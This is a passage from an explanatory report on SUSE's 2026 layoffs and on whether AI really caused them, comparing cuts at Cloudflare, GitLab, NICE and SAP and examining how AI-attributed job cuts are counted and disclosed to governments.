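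But the amount of work coming in may also grow. SUSE packages software written by outside programmers. If they use AI to write more code and release it more often, SUSE's engineers have more to choose from and test. AI can also help people find security flaws, and SUSE may have to fix each one in several supported versions.

Other developers also sometimes stop maintaining software that SUSE's customers depend on. For example, Ingress-NGINX, a program that directs outside web traffic to the right container in a Kubernetes system, was due to be retired after March 2026. In November 2025 SUSE responded by offering customers up to two years of support through RKE2, its own version of Kubernetes. SUSE pointed out that nothing would stop working on the retirement date, but customers who kept using the program would need someone to deal with new flaws. An offer like this commits SUSE to additional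 work.

AI is probably well suited to parts of that work. Adapting an existing fix to an older version of a program has a clear goal, and an AI agent can run the tests to check the result. Someone still has to judge whether the fix is safe for a customer with an unusual set-up, and answer the customer's call if it isn't. If SUSE lost the engineers who know the old versions best, those judgments would become harder just as AI was producing more fixes to review.

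Demirer's advice to managers only partly supports the memo. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, he told Eastwood that an obvious first step is to make teams smaller. Smaller teams need less coordination, which fits van Leeuwen's point about flatter reporting lines. But Demirer would then move resources to the later stages where work piles up: merging changes, releasing products, and maintaining and updating them. Those stages make up much of SUSE's business. He said a company could also make its teams smaller without cutting any developers, by organising them into more teams.

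There is little direct evidence that AI reduces the need for managers. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by about 86%, more than for any other group. They suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. If so, one person could perhaps do the work of both a manager and a programmer, but the study did not count layers of management or test whether the company could remove any of them.

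Companies were removing layers before AI tools existed in their present form. In 2023 Red Hat, where van Leeuwen had spent most of his career, cut just under 4% of its jobs, mainly in administration, and gave focus as the reason. Its chief executive told staff that teams had to deal with each other more directly, "with fewer layers of interface", and "do fewer things better". Van Leeuwen wanted something similar at SUSE three years later.

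### The financial explanation

Van Leeuwen's claim about costs is harder to check than his claims about AI, because outsiders have not seen the relevant accounts and forecasts. The reported profits and debt do not show that SUSE would fail without these cuts. Van Leeuwen may have had a forecast that looked worse, or he may have meant that SUSE could not meet its owner's goals at its current costs.

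AI could also be causing the cost problem without having taken over anyone's work at SUSE. Rivals that save money with AI might lower their prices, and customers might cancel their subscriptions and use AI to maintain free versions of Linux themselves. Both are guesses about what van Leeuwen meant, but SUSE's directors had already warned in the Nuremberg accounts that competitors were investing heavily in AI.

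The tools also cost money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If SUSE had 800 engineers (an assumed number) and spent at the higher rate, it would pay about $8.2 million a year. A company in that position might cut jobs partly to pay for AI, which is different from cutting them because AI has done the work.

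SUSE has made cuts of this size before without AI. In the early 2000s it announced a 10% reduction, according to Smith's *SuSE Linux announces workforce reductions*. It cut about fifty non-technical jobs in Germany and blamed "recent economic trends in the overall industry". Earlier that year it had laid off most of its marketing and product support staff in the United States.

A later round of cuts under Novell, SUSE's owner at the time, shows the risk of relying on a company's own account. Novell cut almost 100 jobs, blamed the global economic downturn and said its SUSE, Linux and open-source work would not be affected. But other sources told Linux Magazine (*Novell openSUSE*) that the cuts had affected around 30 of the 160 people working on openSUSE, the free community version of the system.

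In spring 2026 SUSE was still describing its changes in terms of growth. In the press release *SUSE strengthens leadership bench to accelerate innovation and customer centric solutions*, republished by the American radio station KBEW 98 Country, its technology chief, Thomas Di Giacomo, called the March reorganisation "a direct response to the feedback of our partners and customers" and to market conditions. When SUSE appointed new sales leaders that spring, van Leeuwen spoke of entering "our next phase of growth". By November he was telling staff that the company's structure and cost base would not carry it forward. SUSE's outlook may have worsened in between, or its managers may have become more confident in AI. Press releases about appointments are also normally cheerful, so their tone is weak evidence of what the managers were planning.

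Brauner, the former employee, called the cuts pointless and blamed the pursuit of profit. These are separate charges, because an owner could cut jobs to raise profits and still be right that SUSE did not need those jobs. Brauner gave no figures for either charge, but the earlier rounds of cuts lend some support to his complaint that this "keeps happening".

Van Leeuwen wrote in the memo that he aimed to make SUSE sustainable and resilient in the long term. The memo came before Brauner's post, but it gives a different reason for wanting lower costs. The two reasons are hard to tell apart in practice, because higher profits make a company with large debts more resilient by helping it repay lenders and survive a bad year. How SUSE uses the money would be the clearest way to distinguish them. Paying down debt or hiring people with skills it lacks would support van Leeuwen's account, while a large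 payment to the owner would support Brauner's.

### What the cuts could add to a sale price

For an owner thinking about a sale, as EQT reportedly was in March, a lasting cut in costs is worth much more than one year's savings. The following example uses assumed figures, except for the estimate of 190 jobs. Suppose that each job costs SUSE €100,000 a year, including social contributions:

- Removing 190 jobs saves 190 × €100,000 = €19 million a year.
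- If nothing else changes, annual profit rises by the same €19 million.
- A buyer who pays 15 times annual profit would pay 15 × €19 million = €285 million more for the company.

SUSE's debt does not rise with the sale price, so the whole €285 million would go to the owners. They would have to subtract the one-time cost of the redundancies, which would be about €14 million if severance averaged €75,000 a person, also an assumption.

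The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At €146,000 a job, the average in SUSE's Nuremberg subsidiary, the saving would be about €28 million a year and the gain in value about €416 million. If SUSE spent half the savings on hiring for new roles, the gain in the original example would fall to about €143 million. A buyer might also refuse to pay for savings not yet in the accounts.

If the cuts drive customers away, the same multiplication applies to the lost profit, and every €1 million lost per year would take €15 million off the price. Losing subscriptions worth €19 million a year, only 2% to 3% of SUSE's reported revenue, would cancel the entire gain if those subscriptions cost almost nothing to serve. An owner seeking the highest price therefore has good reason to keep the engineers and support staff on whom renewals depend.

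This calculation doesn't involve AI. EQT could have made it in 2019 or 2023, and so could the owner of any company that might be for sale. AI mainly changes the risk, because SUSE is less likely to lose customers after cutting jobs if tools can do part of the departing employees' work. The owner's wish for a higher price and van Leeuwen's belief in AI could therefore both have contributed to the decision.

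The incentive does not prove the motive either, because it existed throughout EQT's ownership and so cannot by itself explain why SUSE made these cuts in November 2026. The timing would suit a seller, since cuts made at the start of a financial year have the most time to improve that year's results. But companies that are not for sale also often reorganise when a new budget begins.

A savings target that SUSE set before reviewing which skills it needed would be better evidence of motive, as would sale documents that promised buyers a smaller staff. A record of particular tasks that AI had taken over before SUSE chose which jobs to cut would support van Leeuwen's account. Without documents of either kind, outsiders cannot tell whether AI led SUSE to cut the jobs, made the decision easier, or served mainly as an explanation for cuts SUSE wanted anyway, a practice critics call AI washing.

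## Other software companies that cut jobs in 2026

SUSE was one of many technology companies that brought up AI when they cut jobs in 2026. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) mentions the payments company Block, which cut 40% of its staff in February, and Facebook's owner Meta, which cut 10% in May. The companies described here are more like SUSE because they sell software mainly to other businesses. Most are publicly traded, so they publish quarterly results and their managers answer analysts' questions. Outsiders can therefore examine their explanations more closely than van Leeuwen's.

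### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an American company, runs a worldwide network that speeds up websites and protects them from attacks. On 7 May 2026 its founders, chief executive Matthew Prince and president Michelle Zatlyn, told staff by email that the company would cut more than 1,100 of its roughly 5,500 employees, about a fifth of the workforce.

Prince and Zatlyn published the email that afternoon in *Building for the future*. They wrote that the way Cloudflare worked had "fundamentally changed" and that its use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months. Employees in engineering, personnel, finance and marketing were running thousands of AI agent sessions a day. They added that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise" and did not reflect anyone's performance.

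A 600% increase means usage rose to seven times its earlier level. Prince and Zatlyn did not give that level or define "usage", which could mean the number of sessions, the number of people using AI or the amount of text the models processed. Under any of these definitions, the figure measures how much the staff used AI, not how much work it did for them.

Prince gave investors more detail the same day, in Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that 97% of research and development staff used AI coding tools, and that AI agents reviewed every change to the code that runs Cloudflare's services. He dated the turning point to November 2025, when managers began to see people who were "2, 10, even 100 times more productive". He also said that new code, fixed bugs and cleared backlog had grown at a record rate in the latest quarter, but he gave no figures.

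The missing numbers matter because the claim is so large. If only one employee in ten had become ten times as productive and everyone else had stayed the same, Cloudflare's total output would have almost doubled. Its results showed no such jump, although sales would lag behind a rise in output. Demirer and colleagues found that gains in code shrink on the way to a finished release, which would also explain why a company might not become much more productive even if its programmers did.

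#### Which jobs went

Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, said on the call that the cuts affected all functions and regions but had "hardly" touched salespeople with their own sales targets. Prince said the big gains had come among people who talk to customers or write code, and that Cloudflare would need fewer of the people who supported them.

Two weeks later, Prince was much more specific in an article for the *Wall Street Journal*. Angelo quotes him as writing that the "vast majority" of those who left were "measurers", his word for people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue accounting. He contrasted them with "builders", such as engineers, and "sellers". He argued that AI could now measure an organisation in more detail than the best employees could. Both accounts can be true, since every department has managers, but the first gave little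 indication that engineers were mostly safe.

Angelo compares Prince's categories with a study by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory do most of the tasks in finance, legal and management jobs. The study supports Prince only in part, because it found the same for engineers and sales representatives. What AI can do therefore doesn't explain why Cloudflare kept its engineers and salespeople and dismissed the other group. Demand for the work may be a better explanation. A growing company can sell more if its engineers and salespeople get more done, but it has no use for extra audits of its accounts.

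#### Cloudflare's finances and later hiring

Cloudflare (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% from a year earlier, and $4.2 billion in cash and securities. It still made an operating loss of $62.0 million under standard US accounting rules. Its managers prefer an adjusted figure, a profit of $73.1 million, which excludes some costs such as pay in shares.

Cloudflare expected the cuts to cost $140–150 million, or roughly $130,000 for each person who left. Departing employees would receive the equivalent of their base pay until the end of 2026, so the company would save little cash before 2027. This gives some support to the claim that it was not trying to cut costs, at least in the short run. But Cloudflare also forecast that adjusted operating profit would rise from 11.4% of revenue in the first quarter to about 15% for the whole year, and Seifert told investors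 that efficiency would grow faster than revenue.

Adam Borg, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, asked on the call how much the job cuts were meant to offset the cost of AI tools. Prince said AI costs had risen, but probably by less than at some other companies, because Cloudflare runs many of the models on its own machines. He did not say whether the cuts helped pay for the AI tools.

The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, regarded Cloudflare's announcement as the year's most explicit claim that AI was replacing people's work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company's cuts would free money for AI infrastructure. Van Leeuwen's wording at SUSE is closer to Prince's, since he wrote about what tools already do for teams, not about paying for them.

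Prince also guessed on the call that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any time in 2026. It had 4,700 at the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE, down from 5,483 three months earlier. The remaining departures were due by the end of September. Its shares fell more than 16% after the May announcement, which also included a cautious forecast. By the summer Cloudflare had raised its revenue forecast for the year from $2.81 billion to at least $2.86 billion, so the cuts had not visibly hurt sales.

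Cloudflare's engineering team seems to have grown after the job cuts. The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026) reports an increase from 1,308 to 1,894 engineers within weeks, based on the bank BNP Paribas's analysis of LinkedIn data. The size of the increase is doubtful because Cloudflare's total headcount fell by 783 in the second quarter. If it had also hired 586 engineers from outside in that time, about 1,370 people would have had to leave, more than the 1,100 planned cuts. Ordinary resignations could account for some of the gap. Some existing employees may also have moved into engineering jobs or just changed their job titles on LinkedIn. Still, some growth would fit Prince's statement in May that Cloudflare had a record number of open positions.

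### GitLab

GitLab, another American company, sells a platform on which programmers store, test and release their code. All its employees work remotely. On 11 May, four days after Cloudflare's announcement, its chief executive, Bill Staples, published a letter to customers and investors together with the one he had sent to staff. In it GitLab (2026) set out four changes that would reduce the workforce or alter its shape:

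- GitLab would leave up to 30% of the countries where it had small teams.
- It would remove up to three layers of management in some functions.
- It would split research and development into about 60 smaller teams, nearly twice as many as before.
- AI agents would automate reviews, approvals and hand-offs between teams, and GitLab would adjust the number of people in each role accordingly.

Staples told staff that this was "not an AI optimization or cost cutting exercise". That is hard to accept in full, because his fourth point ties staffing directly to what AI agents can do. He also admitted that AI was part of the plan, and one of the company's new working principles was to automate any task an agent could perform.

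However, Staples's reasons for the first two changes would have applied just as well before AI tools existed. GitLab had employees in nearly 60 countries, often only a handful in each, and he did not think it could treat them all well. He also thought eight layers of management were too many for a company of GitLab's size, because each one slowed decisions and filtered what people heard. Staples did not say how many job losses came from each of the four changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how many depended on AI.

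GitLab, like SUSE, began with voluntary separation, but it opened the offer to anyone who did not like the new direction, whereas SUSE had approached only long-serving staff. GitLab staff had until 18 May to apply and were offered the same terms as people who lost their jobs later. Managers had to approve each case, and local rules limited the offer in some countries. GitLab's finance chief, Jessica Ross, later said the company wanted to prevent a trickle of resignations after the reorganisation.

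#### The final number and the forecast

On 2 June GitLab announced that it was cutting about 350 jobs, or 14% of its full-time staff, and leaving 22 countries. That was 37% of the countries it operated in, more than the 30% Staples had mentioned three weeks earlier. GitLab expected the changes to cost $30–35 million, including retention pay for other employees.

GitLab's official reason this time was to "realign its operating structure to optimize execution against its strategic priorities". This wording does not mention AI and closely resembles SUSE's explanation of its own cuts in September. A company can evidently give both an AI explanation and a conventional one for the same round of cuts, so the reason reported depends on which document a journalist quotes. The Next Web's *GitLab to cut 14% of staff and exit 22 countries* points out that neither of the executives quoted in the results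 release mentioned the layoffs.

GitLab's revenue for the quarter rose 23% to $264.2 million, and its net loss shrank from $35.9 million to $5.0 million. It had about $1.36 billion in cash and investments, and had spent $50 million in the quarter buying back shares. The company was therefore under no immediate pressure to save money, although it expected revenue growth to slow to 16–17% for the year.

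That caution came partly from layoffs at GitLab's customers. GitLab charges most customers for each person who uses its platform. On GitLab's earnings call, Ross said customers had given up more of these user licences than the company had expected, mostly because they had cut staff. The total number of licences still grew. SUSE may be less exposed, since a customer that dismisses some programmers still has servers to run.

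Ross said GitLab had taken care to protect its salespeople and engineering headcount. Staples expected research and development to grow in the following quarters. The company planned to reinvest the "vast majority" of its savings in remaining staff, new technology and internal AI tools. Staples had promised in his May letter to pay bonuses of around 10% of salary to employees without an existing bonus scheme.

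Later results fit this promise fairly well. In the quarter to the end of October, revenue rose by 20.2%, and GitLab raised its forecast for the year to at least $1.156 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GitLab Q3 2027* (2026). But its operating loss grew from $15.7 million in the quarter before the cuts took effect to $41.12 million, according to EconoTimes' *GitLab Reports $293.61 Million in Q3 Revenue as Non-GAAP EPS Beats Estimate* (2026). GitLab was spending more than before, even though it had cut a seventh of its staff. Ross had warned in June that profit would be lowest in this quarter because of new investment. Redundancy and related charges were too small to explain the larger loss, since by GitLab's June estimate at most $16 million of them remained to be spread over three quarters.

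GitLab also announced its total before it had finished consulting affected employees. Staples said on 2 June that consultation with some of them had begun only the day before. He had promised in May that GitLab would make no changes in places where local law required a process until that process was complete. SUSE's timetable, with a percentage first and meetings afterwards, is therefore not unusual for a company with staff in many countries.

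### Microsoft, Atera and NICE

In October 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary separation to about 60,000 employees. The number of jobs lost depends on how many accept and whether Microsoft replaces them, so the figure isn't comparable to Cloudflare's 1,100 job cuts or SUSE's 10%. The size of the offer also doesn't show whether AI was a factor.

Two Israeli companies announced cuts in the same week as SUSE. One of them, Atera, makes a platform that IT staff use to manage computers remotely, install updates and fix faults. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский разработчик корпоративного ПО Atera увольняет 10% штата* (2026) reported on 2 November, the day of van Leeuwen's memo, that Atera had dismissed about 30 of its 320 employees, most of them in Israel.

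Atera said it was reorganising to become more efficient and focus on its strategic priorities, and did not cite AI as a reason. It said it would continue to invest in its platform and in Robin, its technology that manages IT systems without human help. The company is private and has raised about $100 million since 2010, including $77 million in 2021. It has thousands of paying customers, but the reports do not give its revenue, its profit or the roles it cut.

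Atera and SUSE both sell tools for administering computers, both have added AI that diagnoses faults, and both cut about a tenth of their staff on the same day. Atera chose not to give van Leeuwen's explanation for its cuts, although its products would have made that explanation sound convincing. A count of AI-attributed layoffs should therefore include SUSE but not Atera, even if the two companies' actual reasons were much the same.

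NICE makes software for call centres and other customer service departments. It employs about 10,000 people, roughly 1,000 of them in Israel. On 4 November The Jerusalem Post's *Layoffs at NICE* reported that the company was cutting about 500 jobs, or 5%. Staff at the Israeli development centre were largely safe because management had earlier promised to keep jobs there.

The Jerusalem Post links the cuts to AI agents that can talk to customers and handle their requests, which threaten the market NICE has long dominated. This is the newspaper's interpretation, not a statement by the company, but NICE's earlier actions give it some support. The company had bought Cognigy, a German start-up that makes conversational AI, for an estimated $1 billion, and had considered selling its fraud prevention business. Its share price had fallen over the past year.

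Globes' *Layoffs mounting up* (2026) quotes NICE as explaining that it wanted to "support customers who are implementing AI solutions". AI is part of the reason, but not in the same way as at Cloudflare. NICE said that its customers were buying something new, which presumably requires different people, and did not say that AI was doing its employees' work. An older product can lose customers to AI even if AI has not made its maker's employees more productive.

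Axonius, an Israeli cybersecurity company with more than $200 million in annual revenue, gave an explanation closer to SUSE's. Globes reports that it laid off 66 people because of changes to its development team and a move to "AI-driven work methodologies". Innoviz, which makes sensors for vehicles, gave no specific reason for cutting 20% of its staff, but it had missed its forecasts and was moving into the drone market, which could plausibly explain the cuts without AI.

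### SAP's unconfirmed plan

SAP, Germany's largest software company and a long-standing partner of SUSE, would cut far more jobs than any of these companies if reports about its plans are right. On 26 November, Bloomberg reported that SAP was considering cutting at least 10,000 jobs. *SAP reportedly plans to lay off 10,000+ employees amid AI push* (Deutscher, 2026) puts this at more than 9% of the workforce. It is about five times SUSE's entire staff.

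SAP has not confirmed the reported job cuts. It told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that it had made no decision, according to Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026). In a separate statement, it said only that it regularly reviews its organisation to match its strategy and customers' needs. Bloomberg's sources said the number of cuts could change, partly because of negotiations with employee representatives.

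There is firmer evidence that SAP expects to shrink. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, had told investors the week before that headcount would decline. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, seemed to suggest otherwise when he said that SAP needed 400 to 500 more data scientists and extra people to introduce new products at customers' sites. Netzwoche concludes that total headcount could stay stable. After 10,000 cuts, that would require hiring many more people than the data scientists Klein mentioned, so Asam's prediction looks more likely unless the cuts turn out much smaller.

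Klein calls the strategy behind the changes "AI-first", meaning that SAP builds AI into its products and its own work. He has not said publicly how many jobs AI could replace. SAP had just reported record quarterly revenue and €24.11 billion of cloud business under contract.

Deutscher writes that product development, engineering and sales at SAP would probably see the largest cuts, although the company had asked other departments to look for savings too. Cloudflare and GitLab, by contrast, tried hardest to keep their engineers and salespeople. Bloomberg's sources may have named those three SAP units only because they are the company's largest. If the report is accurate, though, software companies disagree about which employees AI makes less necessary.

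Location may matter as much as occupation in determining who loses their job. SAP has agreed with staff representatives in Germany on an employment guarantee through 2028, so most of its job losses would probably be in other countries. NICE's promise to its Israeli developers had a similar effect. These earlier commitments protect some employees regardless of what AI can do, and colleagues who do the same job elsewhere may lose theirs instead.

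SAP's previous restructuring programme, announced in 2024, affected about 10,000 positions, mainly through voluntary departures and retraining. Only about 3,500 people eventually left, Netzwoche reports, and total headcount stayed fairly steady because SAP hired new staff for AI work. The programme cost around €3 billion and took more than a year. SAP has usually announced such programmes in January, so a decision on the new one may come in early 2027.

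### SUSE beside the others

The table leaves out Microsoft, because an offer to 60,000 people doesn't reveal how many jobs it will cut.

| Company | Share of jobs | AI said to replace work? | Evidence offered | Roles named | Voluntary step first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | About 20% | Yes, already | AI use up more than 600% in three months; 97% of research and development staff use AI coding tools | Support roles; later "measurers", such as middle managers and finance staff | None announced |
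| GitLab | About 14% | Partly; agents to handle reviews, approvals and hand-offs | No figures | Managers in some functions | Yes, for most staff |
| SUSE | About 10% | Yes, already, with more to come | None published | None, but fewer layers of management | Yes, for long-serving staff |
| Atera | About 10% | No | None | None | None reported |
| NICE | About 5% | No; customers are adopting AI | None | None | None reported |
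| SAP (unconfirmed) | About 9% | Not stated; "AI-first" strategy | None | Product, engineering and sales, according to Bloomberg | Undecided; mostly voluntary in 2024 |

The other five companies also sell AI products, so they share SUSE's commercial reason to appear confident in the technology. This makes Atera's and NICE's restraint more interesting than Cloudflare's enthusiasm. The table cannot show how often AI leads to job cuts, because it leaves out software companies that adopted AI and kept all their staff.

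Van Leeuwen's claim is closest to Prince's, but Prince supported his with figures. The figures were weak evidence because they measured how widely Cloudflare used AI, not what the AI accomplished. Even so, outsiders could question them, and analysts did within hours. SUSE could have published similar figures about its own engineers without revealing much to competitors. Perhaps it saw no need to, since the memo was meant for employees and SUSE has no public shareholders to convince.

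These companies' finances also differ from SUSE's. Cloudflare and GitLab were growing by more than 20% a year and had large cash reserves, and SAP had just had a record quarter. Their cuts show that a software company can reduce its staff without being in trouble. But they are a poor guide to how SUSE will use its savings, because GitLab could afford to put nearly all of its savings into new work, while SUSE has large loans to service and an owner that may want to sell the company.

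Cloudflare and GitLab both hired people, or planned to, while dismissing others, and Klein wants to do the same at SAP. If SUSE follows them, its job advertisements in 2027 will be a better guide to its plans than its total headcount. Advertisements for engineers to build AI tools would fit van Leeuwen's account of changing roles, while advertisements for the same support and packaging jobs in cheaper countries would suggest that cost mattered more.

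#### Flatter management

Cloudflare, GitLab and SUSE, three of the six companies, combined AI with a plan for fewer managers. They are also the three that said AI was taking over work inside the company. Eyal Solomon, who runs the Israeli recruitment firm Ethosia, told Globes that companies give various reasons for layoffs but are all removing middle management. He thinks managers now have to write code or build products themselves with AI tools.

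The recruiter's description is an impression, not a survey finding, but figures from Israel's Employment Service fit it. In September 2026 there were only about 10 vacancies for every 100 people looking for a management job, compared with 95 for every 100 in technology. The figures do not show why demand for managers was so low.

Staples justified removing management layers at GitLab without relying on AI, though AI could plausibly reduce the need for managers. Middle managers spend much of their day collecting information from one group, checking it and passing it on to another, and language models are good at summarising and checking text. Angelo quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that every large company has too many staff and that AI now gives them all a "silver bullet excuse" for job cuts. Andreessen offered no data, and his estimate that many companies are overstaffed by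 75% seems far too high to take literally.

The pattern suggests that managers and administrators at SUSE may lose more than their share of jobs, but they could hardly account for the whole cut, at least in Nuremberg. In October 2024 the Nuremberg subsidiary had 34 employees in its administration, personnel and legal departments, less than 9% of its staff. These departments are the nearest match in its accounts to Prince's "measurers". Even if SUSE closed all three, it would have to cut five more jobs among engineers, salespeople, support staff and their managers to reach 10% in Nuremberg.

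## How layoffs blamed on AI are counted and tested

The numbers in headlines about jobs lost to AI usually come from adding up the cuts in statements like van Leeuwen's. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. It publishes a monthly report on job cuts announced in the United States. Its figures go back to 1989, and it has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

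### What enters the Challenger count

The firm's researchers use sources such as public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance managers. They count a job cut when the employer announces it, which may be years before anyone leaves. They can also count early retirement and similar offers if the employer presents them as part of a reduction.

The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). For 2026, Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the total and the technology figure up to November, and Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) gives the AI figure.

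| Announced US job cuts | All of 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employers | 1,206,374 | 692,510 |
| Technology companies | 154,445 | 178,450 |
| AI given as the reason | 54,836 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of all cuts | 5% | 21% |

Many jobs appear in both the technology row, which groups cuts by the employer's industry, and the AI row, which groups them by reason. AI's share rose partly because the total fell. In 2025 the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors made up 293,753 of the total. Without them, AI's share that year would still have been only 6%, so most of the rise came from employers blaming AI for many more cuts.

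The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May 2026, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026), but only 1,265 in October. It rose to 20,992 in November, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). The monthly count can change substantially depending on when a few large companies announce cuts, so these swings don't show that AI's abilities changed.

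The November figure may be an example, because a single plan lasting several years could explain most of the jump if the firm's researchers classified it under AI. That month, the household goods maker Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier.

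CME Group advises caution with the Challenger count because it doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. Some of the jobs may already be vacant, and a company may cancel the cuts. The count also misses most ordinary layoffs. The Labor Department estimates that American employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in recent years, while the Challenger count for 2026 averages about 63,000 a month. Cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the Labor Department's figure.

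Official statistics measure employment better than private sources do, but they don't record why a job disappeared. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, called the Challenger report and other private sources "clearly inferior" in *Without today's jobs report, next-best data indicate a weakening labor market*. The government's monthly figures also show only the net result of all hiring and departures, so they can't be used to check the number of cuts that employers announce. In November 2026, employment fell by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), while employers announced 75,321 cuts.

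### How a cut gets its reason

Employers give the reasons for layoffs, and researchers at Challenger, Gray & Christmas sort them into categories. The firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) lists 25 categories, including "Restructuring", "Cost-Cutting" and "Market/Economic Conditions". The category counts add up exactly to the year-to-date total, so each job is counted under only one reason. This is a serious limitation because companies often give several. If a company cuts 500 jobs because its sales are weak, its structure is too complicated and AI can do some of the work, all 500 may be counted in a single category.

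In the July report, the researchers counted a 7% job cut at the payments company Visa under AI. Visa had announced the cut as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, which is not the same as replacing the people who do it.

The other, much smaller case was at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. It eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed whether patients' care was necessary, after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so the researchers chose "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the category for cases where an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

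The history of that category suggests that employers' wording can change faster than their use of AI. CFO Dive reports that in the first half of 2025, employers blamed technology for about 20,000 cuts and explicitly blamed AI for 75 of them. By the end of the year, the AI figure had reached 54,836, while "possibly AI" stood at 20,219, hardly higher than in June. In the first seven months of 2026, the researchers counted only the 12 Montefiore jobs as "possibly AI".

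AI-attributed cuts rose from 75 in one half-year to more than 54,000 in the next. AI tools improved during 2025 and more companies used them, but the rise was too abrupt for adoption alone to explain. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the July report that companies had gone from "hedging to aggressively citing" AI.

### Where SUSE's 190 jobs would go

The Challenger count covers US-based employers, so it would mostly exclude SUSE, a European company. Challenger assigns each layoff a location based on the layoff site or the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. A statement about cuts at SUSE's American offices might have added some jobs to the count, but the memo gave only a worldwide percentage. Based on the information available in November, the count most likely includes no SUSE jobs.

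If SUSE were an American company, the researchers would probably count its roughly 190 job cuts under AI. Van Leeuwen named AI and tied it to a smaller need for some roles, which is at least as clear as Visa's statement. He also wrote about the company's structure and cost base, which would fit "Restructuring" or "Cost-Cutting", but the researchers would have to choose one category. All 190 cuts could then be attributed to AI even if AI had made only a few of the jobs unnecessary.

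The September offer to long-serving staff would probably have been counted in a category other than AI, because SUSE said it was aligning the company's structure with its strategy and did not mention AI. Either "Restructuring" or "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" would fit. The latter accounted for 9,819 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026. A company carrying out a single plan could thus add to two or three categories within two months.

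Other tallies follow different rules. Globes counted nearly 2,000 layoffs at Israeli technology companies between the start of October and 17 November 2026, including jobs those companies cut abroad. It combined cuts that employers linked to AI with cuts at companies such as SolarEdge, which gave no explanation and had seen demand fall. A German newspaper that counted this way could include all of SUSE's 10% cut.

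Eurofound's European Restructuring Monitor is Europe's nearest equivalent to the Challenger count. Its staff collect announcements from the media and generally include a case if it involves at least 100 jobs, or at least 10% of the staff at a site with more than 250 people. A 10% cut at SUSE's Nuremberg subsidiary would just qualify if all 390 employees worked at one site. The 14 Czech departures would be too few to qualify. Eurofound has long sorted its cases by type, such as bankruptcy, relocation or internal restructuring. These types describe what a company is doing, so the label "internal restructuring" doesn't show how much AI was involved, if any.

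### What employers tell governments

In March 2025, New York became the first American state to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a mass layoff. Its Department of Labor added the question to the notice that employers must file before the layoff, and those that answer yes must name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in a little over a year, and none ticked the box for technological innovation or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) points out that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI. Employers generally cited other reasons, such as economic conditions, lost contracts or a move.

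New York's count of zero is surprisingly low compared with the Challenger figures, even allowing for differences in how the two sources count layoffs. New York accounted for about 9% of all cuts in Challenger's 2025 count. If AI-attributed cuts had been spread across the states in the same way, roughly 5,000 of them would have been in New York. This estimate is crude, because the Challenger count may assign jobs to a company's headquarters when the people work in another state, and New York's form covers only layoffs large enough to require notice.

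The form may be part of the reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York added the question without changing the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether "automation" covers an AI assistant that staff use, or whether AI has to be the only cause of the layoffs.

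Under a law in force since October 2026, Connecticut also uses layoff notices to find out whether cuts are connected with AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California law takes effect in July 2027 and leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged. The state will publish a quarterly summary.

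New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring and business practices. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

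Another New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would require employers to describe the tasks they were automating and identify the supplier of the AI system. The bill covers jobs lost "in whole or in substantial part" because of AI or other automation. Having to list tasks would make it harder for an employer to blame AI for job cuts without specifics, or to omit AI when it had just bought a system to do that work. But employers would still decide for themselves what counts as a "substantial part".

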